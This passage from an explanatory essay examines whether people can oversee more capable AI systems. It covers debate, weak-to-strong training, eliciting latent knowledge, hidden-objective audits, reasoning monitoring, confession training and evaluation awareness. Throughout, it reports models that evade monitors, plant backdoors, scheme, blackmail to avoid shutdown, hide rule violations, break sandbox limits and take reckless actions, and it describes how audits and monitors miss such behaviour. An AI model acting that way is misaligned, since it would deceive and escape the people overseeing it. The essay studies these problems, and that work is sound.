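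The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is either. Such an argument can therefore be easy to build but practically impossible to refute, which reverses the advantage that debate was supposed to give the honest debater.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

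In the example, an estimator could give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% probability of being correct. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound ($0.999^{1000}$), so it doesn't establish the claim. A prover who doesn't know which step is wrong can't show that any particular estimate is too low, so the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as the opponent, under assumptions that require, roughly, that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. In the 1,000-step argument, raising the estimated probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the chance that the whole argument is sound from 37% to 90%. An honest prover with a true claim therefore needs a less fragile argument, and some true claims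 may not have one. The proof also concerns skilled debaters, and doesn't show that training will produce them.

Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that existing oversight methods typically have experimental support rather than formal guarantees. They also note that these methods focus on single exchanges rather than long tasks in which a system takes many actions.

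### What happens as the capability gap grows?

Assistance has to keep working when the supervised system is much more capable than its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* using games between AI models, in which one model, the guard, tries to stop its opponent from achieving a goal. They measured each model's general capability by its Chatbot Arena rating and fitted lines to show how skill in each role rose with that rating.

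They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 Elo points above the first guard. With a gap this large, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

| Game | What the guards must do | Effect of greater general capability | Calculated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden enemy through discussion | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
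| Debate | A judge must choose the right answer | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden fault in a program | Attackers improve much faster than guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards improve, attackers hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate in this table, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. By this calculation, judges get almost no useful information from a debate at this gap. In the other games, a guard who acted at random would almost never win.

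These percentages come from the fitted lines, and they may be too pessimistic for code. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. More capable attackers won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. The programs were short, though, and the faults were often obvious to people. In Wargames, another AI model decided whether the attacker's plans had worked, so a low success rate there is weak evidence about real escapes. The players in all four games were AI models, and the researchers had told some of them to be deceptive.

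Engels and colleagues also studied whether several small steps would work better than one large one. In this arrangement, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. If every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

$$p_{\text{total}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Suppose guards have a 400-point advantage in the game over equally capable attackers, and every extra point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. One step across a 400-point capability gap then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the overall success rate falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. If guards have no advantage over equally capable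 attackers, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

A chain of assistants can therefore extend oversight when the task already favours the supervisor, but it weakens oversight when the task doesn't. This matters for recursive reward modelling, which also relies on each level to supply a trustworthy assistant for the next. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but in practice a mistake by one assistant might make mistakes by its successors more likely.

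### Fuzzy tasks and real training

Most of these experiments used tasks with answer keys or planted flaws. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says his team doesn't really know why its scalable oversight research made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people reason have nothing to improve.

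That could be a side effect of how researchers choose tasks. To measure progress they need labels they trust, which are easiest to get where people can judge well without much thought. The tasks where help matters most would then be missing from the tests. But the same result would also appear if the methods didn't work on fuzzy tasks. Planted flaws might help tell these explanations apart. Researchers could take a sound report, remove a failed experiment that undermines its conclusion, and see whether an assistant helps people notice that the conclusion no longer has enough support.

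Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies may use them without saying so, and they certainly use AI to review AI, as Leike's team does with Claude. A trial with planted flaws would measure how many more mistakes people catch with Claude's help, which such use doesn't show by itself.

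Even a successful trial would not show whether better judgements produce better models. According to McAleese and colleagues, the ideal experiment would train one model on judgements from people with an AI critic and another on judgements from people without one, then compare the models' code. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that helping people catch more bugs would lead to a better model.

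## Do models trained on tasks people can judge behave well on tasks they cannot?

Scalable oversight is meant to improve people's verdicts on hard tasks. Another reply to the argument is that developers may not need those verdicts. People can judge many tasks reliably, and a model trained on those tasks might learn to give correct answers in general, rather than answers its raters like. It would then also give correct answers on tasks that people cannot judge.

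This reply challenges the argument's second premise, that the training signal reproduces the evaluators' consistent mistakes. Suppose evaluators judge only short programs, where they reliably notice the negative-number bug. A model trained on their verdicts could learn to write code that handles every case, or just every case an evaluator would think of. Either lesson would produce the same short programs, but the long ones could be very different. In experiments, models often do better than their supervision would suggest, though the results are weakest for the reward models that RLHF depends on.

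### Weak supervisors and strong students

Sandwiching uses non-experts to stand in for people supervising a more capable system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model instead. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. Their method has three steps:

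1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do. This result is the ceiling.

A student that simply copied its supervisor would be no more accurate than the supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that the student does better. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered:

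$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points and recovered 60% of the gap.

| Task | What the student had to do | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two labels, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
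| Chess puzzles | Find the best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Predict which response people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last row matters most for RLHF. In the example above, recovering 10% of the gap would raise accuracy from 60% to only 62%. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

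Adding a confidence loss improved results on the language benchmarks. This extra training term rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, the confidence loss made results slightly worse.

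For reward modelling, it helped to train the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. Combined with stopping the later training at the best moment, this recovered roughly 30–40% of the gap. But finding that moment required the correct labels, which developers wouldn't have for tasks people can't judge.

Even a high score here wouldn't settle whether RLHF works, because Burns and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy but didn't train a policy against them. As in the earlier worked example, strong training could still teach a policy any convincing mistake that the reward model scored above the right answer.

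*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) extends the idea by having the weak model write critiques instead of labels, so it only has to suggest a useful change rather than judge the whole answer. The method improved stronger models on tests of reasoning and alignment. The gains depended on the quality of the critiques, so the method filters out poor ones. Developers would need some other reason to trust this filter on a task that nobody can judge.

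### Why didn't the students just copy?

Burns and colleagues think the students already had most of the relevant knowledge from their initial training. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some idea whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show which task the developers want done, and labels with many mistakes can still do that.

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. This resembles overoptimisation, since further training made the student better at predicting the supervisor's labels but worse at the task. In theory, ordinary training on unlimited data should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor,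 which would recover none of the performance gap.

More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that two differences between their set-up and human supervision could make the results too optimistic.

A small model's mistakes may be easier for a student model to ignore than human mistakes, because the student's initial training taught it to predict what people write, including their errors, but not what a small model would say. A very capable model might therefore easily learn to say what a human evaluator would say, and larger models might be better at this.

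The other difference is that the students had probably already seen people answer similar questions. The weak labels had to bring out knowledge that was in the training text, whereas a superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a classification label. It still did much better than the older classifier that supervised it. So prior exposure to human answers can't be the whole explanation, at least for recognising images.

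### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could avoid unreliable labels by collecting judgments only on easy tasks. OpenAI did something like this when it told the InstructGPT evaluators to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. Whether this approach works depends on how well the training carries over to harder tasks.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science questions, arithmetic problems and general knowledge. They gave open models either easy or hard examples to learn from, then tested them on hard questions. Their measure resembles the performance gap recovered, except that it starts from the model's score without any examples:

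$$\frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

The result was usually between 70% and 100%, sometimes with only ten easy examples in the prompt. Easy examples could be a better choice than hard ones when the hard ones had more labelling mistakes. In one test, this happened once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, examples from US eighth-grade classes recovered 74% of the possible gain, while third-grade examples still recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples help mostly by bringing out knowledge the model already has. They needed known answers to score the tests, so even their hard questions were ones that people could answer reliably. They caution that the results may not extend to unsolved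 scientific questions.

For RLHF, it matters more whether a reward model trained on easy tasks can judge harder ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on solutions to competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1–3, then used them to score solutions at all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the test problems right when it wrote 1,024 solutions to each and used such a reward model to choose among them. Without a reward model, models trained on the same levels got at most 46.0% right by taking the most common answer from 256 attempts.

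The reward models also worked as a training signal. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% through reinforcement learning, and Sun and colleagues found that this kind of training could beat methods that used correct answers from all five levels. This result is much better than the one for ChatGPT's reward models. Mathematics may be a favourable case, because an invalid step is invalid in both easy and hard problems, while what makes a chatbot's reply good may differ more between requests.

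Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark into ten levels, then trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on one level at a time. Training carried over best to neighbouring levels. It helped less on more distant levels, and sometimes left the model worse than with no training.

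Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions models struggle with are mostly not the ones people consider hard, so their result weakens the reply less than it first appears to. Their hardest questions are those that most models get wrong, so a trained model may have failed because it couldn't answer them, regardless of what it had learned to aim for. The reply concerns tasks that a model can do but people can't judge. Hase and colleagues came closer to testing such tasks because they used human measures of difficulty. Still, both studies found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test tasks grows, so success on slightly harder tasks is poor evidence about much harder ones.

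All of these tests had definite answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two fuzzy tasks, creative writing and alignment research. They built a substitute reward from a small number of expert comments, trained a model on it until the model began to overoptimise it, and then asked the experts to comment on the new outputs. For creative writing, their best methods recovered 80% of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with three times fewer.

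Ye and Benton's method could save experts a lot of time, but experts still have to keep correcting the substitute reward. Ye and Benton designed the method for tasks that experts can judge well, so it doesn't show what would happen on tasks that experts can't judge well.

### Training on a model's own labels

If human labels mainly point to knowledge that a model already has, developers might be able to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data. (Jiaxin Wen had also led the earlier experiment on misled evaluators.)

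Their algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or changes one at a time. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. For example, if honesty is labeled less harmful than lying, the model can predict that writing correct code is less harmful than cheating the tests. The algorithm also enforces logical rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. Without these rules, it can settle on useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label.

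The researchers then trained models on the finished labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on labels from elsewhere:

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot correct mathematical solutions | 78.1% | Not listed | 77.0% |
| Tell true claims from common misconceptions | 92.0% | Not listed | 90.9% |
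| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | Not listed | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | Not listed | 79.7% |

The last task supports the reply most strongly. Five people who tried it were right only about 60% of the time, so the method brought out an ability that training on human labels would have developed poorly. The researchers knew the right answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. On the third task, the "right" answer was the majority view of four people, so beating human labels means predicting a group's opinion better than a model trained on individual opinions does.

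Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether either assistant was right on tasks people couldn't judge.

The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. This preference matched nothing the model had learned about what makes a poem good, and the method did no better than guessing. Developers can therefore use the method only to bring out concepts that are already prominent in the model, and these may not include the one they need for a new kind of task.

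*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. They search for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the original model, which stops them from fitting accidental patterns in a small set of labels. The theory treats the original model as the best starting assumption available in practice because it was trained on the most data.

But answers can fit together well without being true. Labeling questions by what a well-informed person would believe is also consistent, and a model trained on human writing would have learned those beliefs well. Well-informed people answer questions about common misconceptions correctly, so on those questions their beliefs match the truth. The two sets of labels would differ on questions that such people get wrong. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model was interpreting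 its instructions as intended, and suggest using scalable oversight to do so.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this difficulty with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences because they are too complicated for people to operate, but people can watch the diamond through a camera.

The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People can't follow most of these sequences, but they can say whether the predicted video looks good. The system learns to predict their verdicts, then carries out the actions that lead to the best-looking video.

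Some sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The videos look the same, so people approve of both. But the predictor has to take the tampering into account to work out what the camera will show. In this sense, the system "knows" that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report such facts.

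An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, for instance with a weaker AI system running the vault. They would then hope that it stayed honest in complicated scenes. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce:

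- The direct translator finds what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is plainly safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the camera so clumsily that anyone can tell | No | No | No |
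| A thief tampers with the camera undetectably | No | Yes | None in training |

Training contains only the first two kinds of scene, and both reporters get a perfect score on them. More scenes of those kinds wouldn't distinguish the reporters, and neither would testing them on new easy questions. If training produces the human simulator, the system again benefits from tampering with the camera.

Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenes, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels but an honest reporter matches only 990, so training favours the simulator.

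Language models raise the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a chatbot trained on correct answers might learn either to tell the truth or to say what its questioners believe is true. Asking the chatbot whether it is honest doesn't help, because it would say yes in either case.

This argument shows that the training data can't settle which reporter developers get, so they may still get the honest one. Christiano and colleagues find that outcome plausible at first sight, since the predictor already represents what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. They look for failures in imagined cases because they want a method that works even in the worst case. A developer who accepts some risk could reasonably ask which reporter is easier to learn.

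The answer may depend on the system. The direct translator is simple if the predictor tracks the diamond in terms close to human concepts, such as a list of what is at each point in space, and more complicated if the predictor relies on concepts people don't have. The human simulator needs a good model of people, which language models get from their training text. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer mistakes, which is some evidence for the direct translator, but they were copying small models rather than people.

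Adding more cameras would make tampering harder, although a sufficiently capable system might fool them all. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which uses pairs of situations that produce identical videos, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator answers the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter could also earn that reward by answering falsely, saying the diamond is safe only when it is gone. Researchers might also try to tell the reporters apart by examining the model's internal calculations.

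### Can anyone check that the training carried over?

Some people expect the problem to shrink as developers train models on more kinds of checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the suggestion that this training will carry over to other fields, including fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, which is some evidence for this view.

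Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on it directly. Models' success at writing may come from that training rather than from training on mathematics or code. This removes one piece of evidence for Amodei's suggestion but doesn't show that it is false. Results from Hase and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues make some transfer quite plausible, at least between tasks of the same kind.

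The harder problem is finding out whether good behavior has carried over to tasks people can't judge. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another AI system is honest. They can't reliably judge such designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can check. Bowkis and colleagues call this prediction task a training proxy for designing the experiments. The model might become excellent at the proxy, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty, it may only have learned how systems behave on flawed tests.

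Developers might train two models, each on its own proxy task, and find that each is 95% accurate on its proxy. One model could then design sound experiments 90% of the time and the other only 50% of the time, while reviewers approve 90% of the designs from both. The developers can't tell from the accuracy and approval rates which model to trust. They would have to judge the designs correctly, and they used proxies because they couldn't do that.

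Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when training will carry over to tasks people cannot judge. Researchers could study this using projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that the results are known but the model hasn't seen them. They could train models on several proxies and see which ones led to correct conclusions. AI agents could speed up this work, since they can already run experiments to improve metrics such as performance gap recovered.

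These tests have the same limit as the easy-to-hard studies, because people eventually managed to judge all the work in them. They could show that a proxy fails, but success would not show that it also works on tasks people can't judge. Inferring that it does would be more reasonable if the prediction had held across a wider range of tasks. That inference might be good enough for drafting a literature review, where later readers can correct mistakes, but not for deciding whether to release a system that could do irreversible harm.

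The other option is to improve people's judgement of the real task through scalable oversight. Generalisation would still be useful. Even if a long debate or a careful review with AI help could give a trustworthy verdict, it might take too much work to use on every training example. Developers could train the model on a proxy that is easier to judge, then use the more demanding method on a sample of its work to check that the training had carried over to the real task.

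## Can people judge an AI system's intentions when they cannot judge its work?

Training on a proxy still requires someone to judge a sample of the real work. Another reply to the argument is that people could instead judge what the system is trying to do. Few patients can assess a surgeon's technique, but many could learn something about the surgeon's honesty from whether the surgeon explains the risks, admits to past complications and sometimes advises against a profitable operation. A patient who trusts the surgeon can then ask how the operation went and believe the answer.

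An AI system's intentions here are the aims that best explain what it does across many situations, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A mathematician who couldn't follow an AI system's proof might still find out whether the system was trying to prove the theorem or only to write something reviewers would accept.

### Are intentions easier to judge than work?

A large program can go wrong in many ways, but telling the user about every known fault is a single, simple policy. Language models may also learn the relevant concepts before anyone trains them to behave well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that learning from human text gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values. That should make good intentions easier to train, although a system that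 understands honesty can still deceive people.

The same intention should also show up in both easy and hard tasks. A model that conceals a failed booking may well conceal a failed experiment, and anyone can check whether a booking went through. Developers can create test situations in which bad behaviour is recognisable without technical expertise. For example, they might give a model emails from a fictional company, including one that says the company is about to shut the model down, and see whether it tries to blackmail the sender.

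People can't observe an AI system's intentions directly. They infer them from what the system does and says, or from its internal calculations, and several intentions can fit the same evidence. A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when someone could catch it lying would give the same answers to every checkable question, like the two reporters in the story of the diamond and the camera. The most worrying case is scheming, in which a system strategically pursues a hidden objective, because such a system would have a reason to behave well in tests.

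Training can also favour models that only appear to have good intentions. If developers trained a model directly on its score in tests of intentions, they would remove the bad intentions that the tests detect and favour any that the tests miss, as in the earlier worked example. Using the tests to choose between a few versions of a model favours undetected bad intentions much less, so the value of the tests depends on how developers use them.

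A well-meaning system can still be wrong, just as a surgeon may sincerely recommend an outdated operation. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had the best results of any Anthropic model on the company's main test of behaviour but invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

### What automated audits have found

That test is an automated audit. Developers give an AI investigator a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. The investigator tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate AI judge then scores the record.

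In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls this measure of alignment very imperfect but the best his team has. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Earlier that year, Leike had been nervous enough to write an internal memo about deception and cheating in new models. He now thinks simple remedies work well. For example, his team added training data aimed at harmful behaviour by models acting as agents, and the measured rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero and stayed there.

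This is good news about the behaviour, but weaker evidence about the intention behind it. The team found a fault through its tests and trained against it, which could have removed a harmful aim or only its visible signs. Leike also cites other tests and users' impressions, which make the second possibility less likely but don't rule it out. An AI judge may also overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging.

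Records of ordinary work help people judge a model's intentions because developers didn't invent the situations. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

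Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low when it released Opus 5, but had raised that rating to low by September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Those incidents also show how hard it is to infer intentions from a record of actions. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a faulty test set-up rather than misaligned goals, then retreated from that letter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases that the company considers much less severe. In one category, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and in another it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't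 have. These cases could show eagerness to finish a task, disregard for other people's rules, or both. Neither requires an intent to harm, but the people affected would still want to know about such behavior.

### Can auditors find an objective that someone has planted?

Researchers cannot normally check whether an audit has identified a model's intentions correctly, because nobody knows the model's true intentions. They can create a test with a known answer by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking auditors who do not know the objective to find it.

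In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams of human auditors found it. This shows that such audits can work, but four teams and one model are too few to establish a reliable success rate. The same auditors also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator to run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. One version flattered everyone, one gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra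 tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| A tool that adjusts the model's internal calculations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that starts the model's replies in many different ways | 51.6% |
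| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that gives the model many pieces of text to continue | 58.0% |

The records from the standard audit led the investigator to pursue ideas such as self-preservation, and it missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. The standard scenarios mostly offered chances for serious sabotage, so they were poor at revealing subtler faults. Automated audits of real models may likewise miss faults that their designers didn't think to look for.

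The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time, on average across the tools, when a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly weak training against confessing. They succeeded 22.2% of the time when it had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been explicitly penalised for confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of model best resembles future systems.

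The difference greatly affects how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 87% of hidden objectives, as the best tool nearly did on the easiest models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

Both figures are probably too generous in one respect, because each investigator knew there was something to find and needed only one of its ten guesses to be right, while real auditors need to know which suspicion is right. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model without one. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might do better.

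### What does a model's written reasoning reveal?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it or have another model read it. This can show why a model did something. For instance, GPT-5.2's reasoning, but not its answer, suggested that the model had seen a coding project's release notes in training.

Written reasoning helps most when a task is so complicated that the model has to work through it in words. The reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, and a model may be able to make a simple dishonest choice without writing anything down. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could also make it less informative.

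OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this evidence valuable but "fragile", Gizmodo reported. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

Astra scored better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, but one of the main ways to check that judgment of its intentions got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about its design, which repeats some of the model's internal processing, becoming normal across the industry. They feared this would eventually lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

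### Looking for intentions inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations. In principle, this can work even when the model's behaviour is misleading, because its computations might differ when it does the same thing for different reasons.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into features people can often interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues used it on a model with a planted bias against AI regulation. It revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which the investigator used to decide what to ask about. The investigator then found the bias in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But with the helper that started the model's replies in different ways, the investigator found the bias in 15 of 16 audits without looking inside the model.

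Across all the behaviours, the tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Some of the evidence was hard to interpret, and some was false. For a model that faked its way past programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, and the investigator asked general questions about coding without discovering the cheating. When the honesty tool adjusted the model's activations, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have.

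Tools that find planted objectives may miss ones that develop by accident, just as the probe in Wen and colleagues' study failed on accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of a model, which may make planted objectives easier to find than accidental ones.

Internal evidence can still help people interpret behaviour they have already noticed. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations indicated that the model registered these actions as transgressive while taking them, which counts against the most innocent explanation, that it didn't recognise the limits it was crossing.

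### Can developers train models to confess?

The most direct way to learn about a model's intentions is to ask it. But ordinary training gives a model little incentive to answer reliably, since admitting to cheating could lower its reward. OpenAI's confession training, described in 2025, tries to remove the incentive to hide cheating. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed the instructions, and training rewards the report for its honesty rather than for the answer's quality.

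In one example from The Decoder's account, a model added an incorrect word count to each sentence, which made the answer appear to meet the requirements. The model's report correctly stated that it had failed to meet them.

OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge. The model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, as the argument against RLHF predicts, but its confessions became more accurate. This suggests that rewarding convincing answers doesn't have to make everything a model says less honest.

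In stress tests, the model broke a rule and then hid it 4.4% of the time. If that is a share of all the tests, the share of violations it hid is higher. For example, if it broke a rule in half the tests, it hid 8.8% of its violations. OpenAI presents confessions as a way to diagnose faults, not to prevent them.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that honesty about small things could carry over to more serious ones. They trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then instructed the models to pursue a hidden harmful objective alongside a user's task. Questioning the trained models detected these objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The untrained model lied under the same conditions and scored 0.

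The researchers had stated the hidden objective in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report something it had just read. An objective that developed during training might be harder for the model to describe. Training can also make models less likely to reveal their objectives, as Sheshadri and colleagues showed when they taught their models not to confess.

Confessions also can't reveal mistakes that the model hasn't noticed. A sincere report on a long proof might list every step the model doubts and leave out the one that is wrong.

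### What if the model suspects a test?

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This weakens evidence about its intentions, because it might be behaving well only because it suspects a test. Similarly, a patient learns less about a surgeon's honesty if the surgeon knows an inspector is in the room.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside the limits of its test environment. Mythos 5.2 used material from outside those limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister version were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their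 behavior in real use harder to predict.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model suspected a test in 80% of the scenarios and never broke the limits in those. An overall rate of 3.1% would then mean that it broke the limits in 15.5% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing. If suspicion made no difference, the rate in real use might be close to 3.1%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so developers need some way to estimate the effect of suspicion.

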